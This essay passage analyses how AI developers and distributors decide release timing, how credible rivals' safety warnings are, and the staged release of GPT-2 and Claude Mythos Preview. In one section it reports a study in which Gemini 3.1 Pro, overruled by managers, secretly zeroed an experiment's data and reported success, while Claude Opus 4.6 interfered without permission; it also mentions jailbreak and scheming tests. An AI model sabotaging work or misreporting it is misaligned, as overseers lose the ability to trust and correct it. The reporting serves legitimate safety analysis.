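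The developer could also pay the distributor to wait. In the table, the developer gains 12 from waiting and the distributor loses 6, so any payment between 6 and 12 leaves both better off. Giving the developer a right of approval leads to the same date without a payment, because the distributor gains too little from an early launch to compensate the developer for agreeing to one.

A payment is hard to negotiate, however, when the two companies disagree about the risk, and in early 2023 neither OpenAI nor Microsoft could estimate it reliably. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for money and computers, so it was in a poor position to insist. And because ChatGPT competed with Bing, Microsoft had some reason to suspect OpenAI's motives in any advice to slow down.

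That suspicion is also the main objection to letting the developer decide. Suppose testing is complete, so waiting no longer lowers the risk. The distributor earns 10 more by launching now, but its product takes 8 in sales from the developer's own app. Together the companies gain 2 from the early launch. But a developer with a right of approval would refuse it unless the distributor paid at least 8, and could easily describe the refusal as caution.

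### When the distributor holds the model back

Microsoft was the cautious party in 2025, although it had begun the year by adding DeepSeek's R1 model to Azure unusually fast. In May it added Grok 3, days after xAI's chatbot had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Adds Musk’s Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI’s Disapproval*. xAI blamed this on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

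xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, just after the chatbot had praised Hitler on the social network X. Microsoft had been preparing to sell the model, but spent July on its own safety checks, TechStory reported. The Verge learned that the results were "ugly", as Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, recounts, and in August Microsoft gave the model only to selected customers. It opened Grok 4 to the rest on 29 September, with added safety controls, in Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* (2025).

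The chatbot's behaviour in July and the test results explain Microsoft's delay better than a commercial motive does. Microsoft shares in the profits of OpenAI, which competes with xAI, but that was also true in May, when Microsoft took on Grok 3 without a comparable delay. Microsoft may have been protecting its reputation with business customers as much as anyone's safety.

The example above helps explain why Microsoft behaved so differently in the two cases. In early 2023 it had no substitute for GPT-4 and a rare chance to win users from Google, so it had much to gain from speed. In 2025 Azure already offered many strong models, so Microsoft lost little by going a few months without Grok 4. A distributor with several suppliers risks little by being strict with any one of them, but its strictness also achieves less because the supplier can sell elsewhere, as xAI did in July by offering Grok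 4 directly to anyone who wanted it.

A distributor can refuse to sell a model that does badly in its tests, while an outside evaluator such as METR can publish criticism but cannot stop a sale. When Microsoft was testing Grok 4 in July, xAI had not yet published any safety results for it. But the public heard about Microsoft's findings only through The Verge's unnamed sources, and other distributors could not use those findings to decide whether to sell the model.

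Apple also handled a later problem with Grok privately. In January 2026 people were using the chatbot to make sexualised images of real women, and in some cases children, without their consent. Three US senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. In a letter published by Wyden's office, they argued that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims, including in court, that app stores are safer than downloading software directly. That gave Apple and Google a financial reason to act, since those claims help them defend their control over which apps people can install.

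Neither company answered in public, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. In April NBC News obtained Apple's private reply. Apple had found both apps in breach of its rules and asked for a plan to improve moderation. 9to5Mac reports that Apple then rejected a first update of Grok because the changes did not go far enough. Next, it accepted a revised version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. It approved Grok after more changes. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* counts only one rejection before the approval. Both outlets report that Apple made the threat in private, and MacTech (2026) notes that Apple never carried it out.

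The letter shows that a distributor can get a developer to change a product that is already on sale, but also that its means of doing so are crude. Rejecting an update leaves the previous version of the app in the store, and Grok makes its images on xAI's computers, which Apple does not control. Only removing the app would have lost xAI new users, and people could still have reached the chatbot through a web browser. Apple's pressure probably contributed to the changes, but xAI was also facing public anger and political pressure in the same weeks, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to Apple.

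### What a contract can settle

Companies can agree in advance who decides on a launch. The 27 April 2026 revision of the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI was at least the third since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The new terms, as summarized by Microsoft (2026), cover money and sales channels in some detail but include no procedure for delaying an unsafe model.

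| Contract term | How it affects the release date | Microsoft and OpenAI since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right of approval | One company can stop the other from launching | Not among the published terms |
| Exclusive licence | No second distributor can launch the same model | Ended; Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032 |
| Right to ship first | Sets the order of launches, but not the date | OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, with one exception |
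| Access to unreleased models | Lets a distributor test an unfinished model, or launch it | The published terms give no delivery date for new models |
| Revenue share | Gives the company that receives it a reason to want early sales | OpenAI pays Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI |

Until April, Microsoft was the only cloud company that could sell OpenAI's models through a stateless interface, one that keeps no memory of earlier requests. Microsoft's version of a joint statement with OpenAI confirmed this as recently as 27 February. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft's shares fell by about 3 percent on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, so investors seem to have valued the exclusive rights.

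The end of exclusivity could help or harm safety. OpenAI no longer depends on one distributor, so it could move its sales away from a careless one. But several distributors of the same model may now race each other to launch products built on it, as rival developers do with their own models. Amazon announced on the day of the change that it would offer OpenAI's models within weeks, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft End Exclusivity*, an article by the software vendor Chatly.

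Microsoft's right to ship first could delay a release for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI's products go to Azure first "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Under a literal reading, Microsoft keeps its priority if it wants to support a product but cannot yet do so. OpenAI might then have to wait for Microsoft's engineers, and the summary includes no time limit.

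The revenue share gives Microsoft an interest in OpenAI's early sales, though the cap weakens that interest. A six-week delay only postpones some of Microsoft's money if OpenAI's payments will still reach the cap before 2030, but otherwise it reduces the total. OpenAI no longer earns a share when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, but its name is still attached to them. An early launch by Microsoft is therefore less attractive to OpenAI than it was in 2023.

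Whether a right of approval would help in a case like Bing Chat depends on who holds it and what it covers. In 2019 Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, wanted the company to honour a promise to stop competing with any rival that came close to building human-level AI safely, and to help that rival instead. As the Microsoft deal closed, Amodei discovered that it gave Microsoft a veto over any such step, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation. Microsoft's right of approval made it harder for OpenAI to stop competing.

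The Indian trial shows a second weakness. Microsoft already had the model, so it could start the trial before dealing with the safety board. Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech* cites reports that OpenAI has since been handing over new models at the last minute. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, late delivery is a more reliable safeguard than a vote, because a distributor can't launch a model it doesn't have. But it also gives the distributor less time for its own tests. Bing's worst behaviour appeared in long conversations inside Microsoft's product, where Microsoft was better placed than OpenAI to look for it.

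A contract could avoid this trade-off by separating permission to test from permission to launch. The distributor would get the model months early, but the model would run on computers the developer controls, and the developer would open it to outside users only after both companies approve. If the distributor needs its own copy of the weights, the contract could penalize launching without approval. In the example, a penalty of just over 6 would be enough to make the distributor wait. The penalty would have to apply to small public trials as well as full launches, since in Bing's case the first users were part of a trial.

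## What does a warning about another firm's product do?

A company that has no right to stop a launch can still object to it, as OpenAI reportedly did before Bing Chat launched. An objection can give the other firm information it lacks, or create a record that shifts the blame if the product later fails. It can also slow a competitor down, because the competitor has to investigate or reply, and it can prompt regulators or customers to act if the warned firm does nothing.

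A single warning can serve several purposes. A developer that tells a distributor that the distributor's chatbot isn't ready may be sharing a real test result, protecting its own reputation and keeping a competing app off the market for a few more weeks. A warning with a selfish motive can still be true. A rival may be the best-informed critic, because it builds similar models, knows where they tend to fail and has a reason to look for faults.

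A warning's effect also depends on who receives it. A private message leaves a record and gives the other firm time to fix the fault, but it doesn't reach customers. A public post reaches customers and regulators immediately, and the company that wrote it may gain sales from the alarm it causes.

### How far to believe a rival

Suppose 30 percent of new AI products are seriously unsafe. A rival warns about 90 percent of the unsafe ones, but also about 60 percent of the safe ones, because any doubt about a competitor helps the rival's own sales. Out of 1,000 products, 300 are unsafe, and the rival warns about 270 of them. It also warns about 420 of the 700 safe ones. Since 270 of its 690 warnings are correct, a listener who hears one should raise their estimate of the chance that the product is unsafe from 30 percent to about 39 percent.

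An independent tester also warns about 90 percent of unsafe products, but about only 10 percent of safe ones. It gives 340 warnings, of which 270 are correct, so its warning raises the chance to 79 percent. The same arithmetic covers silence and combinations of the two, if the tester reaches its verdict without being influenced by the rival:

| What the listener learns | Chance that the product is unsafe |
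|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| The rival warns | 39% |
| The rival says nothing | 10% |
| The tester warns | 79% |
| The tester finds no fault | 5% |
| The rival and the tester both warn | 85% |
| The rival warns but the tester finds no fault | 7% |

The rival catches as many unsafe products as the tester does, and its warnings are weak evidence only because so many of them are false. The listener learns more from the rival's silence than from its warnings, because silence means that a competitor with every reason to complain has found no problem.

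A customer who would drop a product only if it were more likely than not to be unsafe should keep using it after the rival's warning. But if a test is cheap, the warning may be a good reason to order one, because the result will move the chance that the product is unsafe to either 85 percent or 7 percent. A second rival's warning would raise that chance to 49 percent if the two companies had investigated separately, but would add almost nothing if both were reacting to the same news story.

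### When words alone are believable

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a better-informed speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's gives only a rough indication of the truth.

Suppose that a product's danger is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and that a distributor wants to delay the product by that many days. A rival knows the true number but would like the delay to be 10 days longer. If the distributor believed the rival's exact numbers, the rival would add 10 to the true one. The distributor would then subtract 10, the rival would add 20, and the distributor would soon learn nothing from exact numbers.

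A report of "low" or "high" can still be honest. The distributor takes "low" to mean 0 to 30 and delays the product by 15 days, the middle of that range. It takes "high" to mean 30 to 100 and delays by 65. At a true danger of 30 the rival wants 40 days, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to exaggerate below that point or to play the danger down above it. If the rival wanted only one extra day, it could credibly use seven grades of danger. If it wanted 25 extra days or more, nothing it said would be believable. (These figures assume that the loss to each side grows with the square of the gap between the delay it wants and the delay it gets.)

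According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, while one whose interests are exactly opposed to the listener's can convey nothing useful. Rival AI developers are somewhere between these extremes. They compete for customers, but a catastrophe caused by one of them could also hurt the others or bring strict regulation on the whole industry. A developer's unsupported warning about a rival's product is therefore more credible when the danger would also affect the developer than when the fault would only embarrass the rival.

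### Evidence that others can check

A listener needs much less trust in a speaker who produces evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied speakers who can present verifiable information to a decision-maker. A sophisticated listener who knows what information exists and what the speaker wants may learn the whole truth from a single interested party, by assuming that anything omitted is unfavorable to the speaker. A developer with good test results will publish them, so one that has run the tests and publishes nothing probably has worse results. The developer with the next-best results then gains by publishing too, to avoid being taken for one with worse results, and so on down to the worst.

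Most customers don't know which tests a developer should have run, so they can't tell what is missing. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties doesn't generally solve this problem, but can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Each side then has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out. A rival can help customers just by pointing out that a safety report doesn't exist.

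Few warnings are pure cheap talk or fully verifiable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as two ends of a continuum, with the penalty for lying increasing from the first to the second. A named researcher's specific claim about a public model falls between them, because other people can try the model and a false claim would damage the researcher's reputation.

### Paying to be believed

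A warning that has a downside for the speaker is more credible if the downside would be greater for a dishonest speaker than for an honest one. The economist Michael Spence applied this idea to education in 1973. As *Good News and Bad News* summarises it, talented workers use higher education to signal their talent to employers, which works because studying is easier for them than for others.

A deposit could do the same for warnings. Suppose a rival gains 10 by delaying a competitor's product, but loses a deposit of 30 if the independent tester then finds no fault. The tester clears 90 percent of safe products, so a false warning costs the rival 27 on average, more than the 10 it gains. The tester misses 10 percent of unsafe products, so a true warning costs only 3 on average. A rival that knows whether the product is safe will then warn only if it is unsafe.

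Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then an OpenAI director, applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The report is mainly about how governments and companies can credibly reveal their intentions. It cautions that signals can confuse some audiences and that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. The conflict with security is acute for safety warnings, because a rival that publishes its method for getting weapons instructions out of a model supports its claim but also helps anyone who wants the instructions.

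A company's willingness to bear a cost can also mislead. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a firm can gain by making its competitors' business more expensive. Unlike a price war, this can be profitable even if no competitor leaves the market, and the firm may accept higher costs itself if its rivals' costs rise more.

Suppose a developer's warnings lead to a compulsory test. The developer already has the staff and needs one extra week, but its rival needs six. At the rate at which model versions lose revenue share on OpenRouter, the developer loses about 7 percent of its starting share and the rival about 34 percent. The developer may therefore benefit from the rule overall, despite its own loss. To judge whether support for a rule is sincere, one has to compare the supporter's costs with everyone else's.

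### What drug companies' petitions show

To find out how often firms use warnings strategically, a researcher would want many warnings, each already assessed by someone who had examined it. The AI industry has no such collection, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does. When a brand-name drug loses its patent protection, other companies can sell generics, which are cheaper copies, once the FDA approves them. Anyone may raise safety concerns about a generic by sending the FDA a "citizen petition", and makers of brand-name drugs often do.

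Drug makers can gain a great deal by delaying competition. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug with US sales of $7.9 billion in 2014. If competition reduced its price by only 10 percent, a three-month delay would be worth $198 million to its maker. A petition that causes such a delay can therefore be worth filing even if it will almost certainly fail.

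Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, examined every petition filed with the FDA against a pending generic drug between 2011 and 2015. Brand-name companies filed 92 percent of them. The FDA rejected 92 percent of all the petitions, and 98 percent of those that arrived within six months of the end of a patent or another exclusive right.

These rates look less damning when compared with those for petitioners who had no drug to protect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety*, looked at petitions from individuals, non-profit groups and others who were not manufacturers. The FDA denied about 87 percent of the petitions it had decided, mostly because it found the scientific evidence weak or disagreed with the petitioner's reading of it.

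| Petitions | Period | FDA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Against pending generics, counted by Carrier and Minniti | 2011–2015 | 92% denied |
| The same, filed within six months of a patent's or other exclusive right's expiry | 2011–2015 | 98% denied |
| Against pending generics and similar products, counted by the FDA | 2008–2023 | 71% denied, 22% granted in part, 4% granted, 3% withdrawn |
| From individuals, non-profits and other non-manufacturers, counted by Chen and colleagues | 2001–2013 | 87% denied |

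The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* covers 265 petitions. Its table for the fiscal years 2011 to 2015 shows that the agency denied 69 percent and granted another 25 percent only in part. Carrier and Minniti report a higher denial rate, probably because they define denial differently. Their rate is plausible if they counted most partial grants as denials. Partial grants can be trivial, and Chen and colleagues found some in which the FDA had agreed only to forward a comment to another office.

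The timing of petitions is better evidence of motive than their rejection rate, but it can mislead. Feldman and colleagues found that companies most often filed petitions against generics within six months of the generic's approval, and called many of these a last-ditch effort. But since 2007 the FDA has had to answer such petitions within a fixed period, first 180 days and now 150. If it holds back an approval until it has answered, the approval will come within about six months of the petition, whenever the company filed it. The pattern would then suggest that petitions cause delay, but not that companies timed them to do so. A patent's expiry date is a more useful reference point because a petition can't change it. Carrier and Minniti found that 39 percent of petitions arrived in the six months around the end of a patent or other exclusive right.

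Individual cases add to the suspicion. According to *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*, Mylan filed a petition in January 2015 against Teva's version of the EpiPen, an emergency allergy treatment. Teva had applied for approval in 2008 and had handed over detailed product descriptions in a lawsuit in 2010. The gap of more than four years makes it unlikely that Mylan was responding to a newly discovered danger. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that another company, ViroPharma, made 46 filings about a single drug, including 24 petitions, without any supporting clinical data, and that the delay cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy, also gives a total of 46, but counts 43 petitions and three lawsuits.

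The total delay that petitions cause is disputed. The FDA reported only ten delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015. But it doesn't count a delay if it answers the petition within the deadline, even if it would have approved the generic sooner without the petition. In some cases it rejected the petition and approved the generic on the same day. This suggests that the approval waited for the petition decision, but the FDA may have decided earlier and held back the announcement. The official count is therefore probably too low, and outsiders cannot work out the true one.

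Petitions have since become rare. In September 2019 the FDA issued guidance that it would refer petitions filed mainly for delay to the FTC. The FDA resolved 28 petitions in fiscal 2017 but only three in fiscal 2023, when it received four and reported no delayed approvals. It thinks the guidance may have contributed to the decline. If so, many of the earlier petitions were not urgent enough for companies to have filed them at the risk of an investigation.

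The strategic reading fits many of the late and repeated petitions. But the FDA granted 68 of the 265 petitions at least in part, so companies with an obvious interest were sometimes right. The main difference for AI is that a developer's criticism of a rival's model delays nothing unless somebody acts on it, whereas a petition can delay a product while the FDA prepares its answer. The criticism's commercial value comes from the doubts it raises among customers and any new rules that follow.

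### Criticism of xAI

In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). An OpenAI researcher admitted they had hesitated to comment because they worked at a competitor, but added that "it's not about competition" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*).

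Readers could not check that assurance, but they could see for themselves that xAI had published no card. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, xAI had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included promises to disclose models' capabilities and be open about risk assessments, so the critics were holding it to a standard it had accepted. Marks also pointed out that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, which other users could test.

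The critics had much less evidence about how dangerous the model was. Marks said one could only wonder which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly. That complaint is about missing information and does not show that Grok 4 would help somebody build a weapon. Two rivals made it, but both were reacting to the same missing document, so the second complaint added little to the first.

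xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks made the silence more telling by insisting that the company had run safety tests. By Milgrom and Roberts's reasoning, a customer should be more suspicious of a company that has results and withholds them than of one whose results are still on the way. There are innocent explanations, since writing a report takes time and xAI may simply not have valued it.

OpenAI, one of the critics' employers, had also failed to publish a model card, for GPT-4.1. That makes the practice Marks appealed to look less settled, though it doesn't excuse xAI. xAI changed Grok's instructions to stop it looking up Musk's views, published the changes, and eventually issued a model card. The criticism may have helped bring this about, but so may Microsoft's tests and the outcry over Grok's praise of Hitler.

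### Testing each other's models

In a more useful exercise the same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August 2025. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the interface customers use and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards to test the models' underlying behaviour.

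In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models did best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. They did less well at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. They refused to answer as many as 70 percent of difficult factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best in tests for scheming, which means deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden aim.

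Anthropic reported that o3 behaved best of the OpenAI models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, including requests for detailed drug-making instructions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

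A company's praise for a competitor's model is more believable than its criticism, because it has little reason to claim falsely that the competitor's model beats its own. OpenAI's report on how well Claude obeys instructions therefore deserves more weight than the same statement from Anthropic would. However, OpenAI's test replayed conversations that people had developed by attacking OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI acknowledged that a model that withstands attacks designed for another may still have weaknesses of its own. In one of the jailbreak tests, correcting the automatic grader's mistakes brought the Claude models level with o3.

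Publishing also hurt OpenAI less than it might seem. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 three weeks earlier, so the unflattering results concerned models it was replacing, and its report repeatedly mentioned GPT-5's improvements. The companies tested only models already on sale, so the results came too late to affect any of those releases.

The arrangement also depended on goodwill. Techzine reported that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude soon after the tests over an alleged breach of its terms of use, though both companies said this was unrelated to the tests. Because a developer can end a rival's testing by cutting off its account, a regular programme would need a right of access for safety tests that commercial disputes don't affect.

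A later study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), came closer to a warning that anyone can check. It tested models from six developers in simulated workplaces. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic, and the lead researcher did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme. In one scenario, managers at a fictional AI laboratory have overruled an AI agent's objection to an experiment on a model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros, reported a successful run, and admitted this only when asked directly.

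Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 acted secretly in one run, and the ten other models never did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of its 20 runs, but told the team.

This result from a rival's staff was unflattering to Google, but the study includes information Google could use to dispute it. The researchers published all 240 transcripts from the scenario, used a testing tool that anyone can download, and had one of OpenAI's models classify the results. They also disclosed that they had refined the scenario on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might fail in scenarios nobody had tried. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced text stating that it might be in a test.

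Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged 11 of 20 runs, which by the study's statistical method is compatible with a true rate of between 34 and 74 percent. For the ten models with no secret sabotage in 20 runs, the true rate could be as high as 16 percent. Gemini is therefore very likely worse than those ten models in this scenario. Whether the result holds more generally depends on how the researchers chose the scenario, and more runs can't settle that. Google could help settle it by designing its own scenarios and publishing how Claude behaves in them.

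### The charge of regulatory capture

Some warnings concern advanced AI in general rather than a specific product. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means using fear to obtain rules that keep competitors out. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). In 2026, critics made the related charge that Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview for publicity.

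The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker claimed on a podcast to have heard that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought the company might one day be the world's only private company (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast, repeated the charge of regulatory capture and warned that an AI regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval, while China faced no such limits.

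Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. If that is accurate, the charge is weak for start-ups, because a rule can't raise the costs of a company it exempts.

The exemptions don't rule out every version of the charge, because a large developer that already runs extensive tests can still gain on a large rival that doesn't, as in the example of the one-week and six-week delays. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a July 2026 essay in which Amodei called for compulsory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation. Those controls may be justified on security grounds, but they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

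Other leaders' proposals also suited their companies. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued the same month that open models give American developers and cyber defenders more tools. Nvidia can sell more chips when more companies build and run models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body funded by the industry, which Google could afford more easily than most companies. Sacks and Baker are investors, and investors often do well when regulation is light. Everyone in this debate has an interest in the outcome, and that alone doesn't refute their arguments.

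Baker also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and encouraging opposition to data centres. Amodei denied being the main cause and blamed a wider loss of trust. If Baker is right, the warnings are not simply profitable for Anthropic, which needs data centres as much as its rivals do. A company that asks for government action also can't control which companies it will affect, as the US order against Anthropic's own models in June 2026 showed.

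Kahn compares AI with restaurants. San Francisco's restaurants have to follow rules on food safety and employment, which are probably easier for large chains to meet than for small restaurants. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison fairly answers the claim that regulation must end competition, but it is less useful for frontier AI, where only a few companies can afford to compete and a rule that delayed one of them could change the market noticeably. It is better to judge each proposed rule by the danger it would reduce and the companies it would burden, whoever proposed it.

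### What makes a warning usable

A rival's most valuable contribution is a test that others can repeat. In the example, the chance that the warning is right is 39 percent before an independent tester repeats the test. It rises to 85 percent if the repeat confirms the warning and falls to 7 percent if it doesn't. The drug petitions also suggest that outside evidence helps. Chen and colleagues report that the first two successful petitions from state attorneys general included data prepared by outside experts, while four earlier ones without such data had failed. For an AI model, the rival should supply the test with the exact version, the prompts, the number of runs and the full transcripts, including those in which nothing went wrong. If the prompts are themselves dangerous, the rival can give them only to the developer and an independent tester.

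The warning should also name the threshold that the result crosses. Without one, both sides can accept a test score and still disagree about whether it matters. A threshold from the accused developer's own safety policy is best, because the developer can't easily call it a competitor's invention. The critics of Grok 4 had this advantage because they asked for the kind of report xAI had promised in Seoul.

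Private notice before publication gives the developer time to repair the fault. It also makes the rival giving notice more credible, since a company that only wanted to frighten customers would gain less by letting its competitor fix the problem first. The notice needs a fixed publication date, or the developer can ignore it. A dated notice also prevents either company from changing its account in its own favour after an accident. US drug petitioners must certify when they learned of the information they rely on and include unfavourable data they know about. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* proposes also requiring them to file within a year of discovering the problem. A year is far too long for AI, because a frontier model has lost nearly all its market share by then, so a limit of a few weeks would be more suitable.

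Finally, the developer should have to answer by publishing a repair, a failed attempt to reproduce the result, or its reasons for thinking the threshold is wrong. Deadlines make a large difference. The FDA has 150 days to answer petitions against pending generics, but the ordinary petitions that Chen and colleagues studied took 2.85 years on average. However, the FDA says it has met its deadlines partly by taking staff from other work, including petitions about safety. An AI developer facing many weak complaints would have the same problem, so it should have to answer only warnings that include a repeatable test.

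The deadline for AI should be about two weeks, because the median frontier version loses three quarters of its revenue share in the 150 days that the FDA gets to respond. A launch should have to wait for the answer only if an independent tester has already reproduced the result and found that it crosses the threshold. Otherwise a firm could delay a competitor just by filing complaints, as the FTC accused ViroPharma of doing.

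## Does restricting a dangerous model reduce harm?

A developer that thinks its model is dangerous can give it to some people and keep it from the rest. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator it feared people would use to write fake news and spam. It announced the model on 14 February but published only a small version, followed by larger ones in May and August. The largest version came out that November, 264 days after the announcement (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*).

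By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found that readers often thought GPT-2's text credible and that software alone could not detect it reliably. It concluded that releasing a model in stages gives a developer time to study the risks between versions, and it urged developers to coordinate what they publish. But the lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't show that the wait prevented any. Few people may have wanted to misuse such a weak model, and those who did could already get a full-sized copy, because two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own in August.

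A restriction reduces harm only if some of the people it excludes would have done damage with the model and could not get the same ability elsewhere. If it is meant to give defenders a head start, the defenders also have to use that time. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 provides much better evidence on these points than the restriction of GPT-2 does.

### A model for fifty organisations

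Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale because of its skill at breaking into computers. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's 7 April announcement, reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine.

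The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested the model on a simulated company network it had built. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

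Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to help them find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

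In the best-known result, Mozilla reported that Firefox 150, the version of its browser released in April, fixed 271 flaws it had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. A search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to the Mozilla post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, but no human team would have found so many so quickly.

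A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Mozilla could fix its own browser, but much of the internet depends on open-source projects that volunteers maintain. According to Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (22 May 2026), the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic had reported another 530 to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

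Anthropic expected that number to rise, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and it thought it had missed some unannounced patches. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up, and it had another 827 confirmed flaws to report. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only flaws already patched, the true average is longer. The limited number of people available to check and repair flaws therefore limited how much the head start could help open-source software.

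### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners that day. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the public got a model about as capable as the one Anthropic had withheld. However, Fable 5 had filters that passed requests about hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8, while partners used Mythos 5 without those filters.

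The filters are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests, including disguised ones. They interrupted fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In Anthropic's hacking tests, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody in those tests tried to evade them. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would defeat the filters on almost any request. The outsiders found none in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test before the release. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they did much harm.

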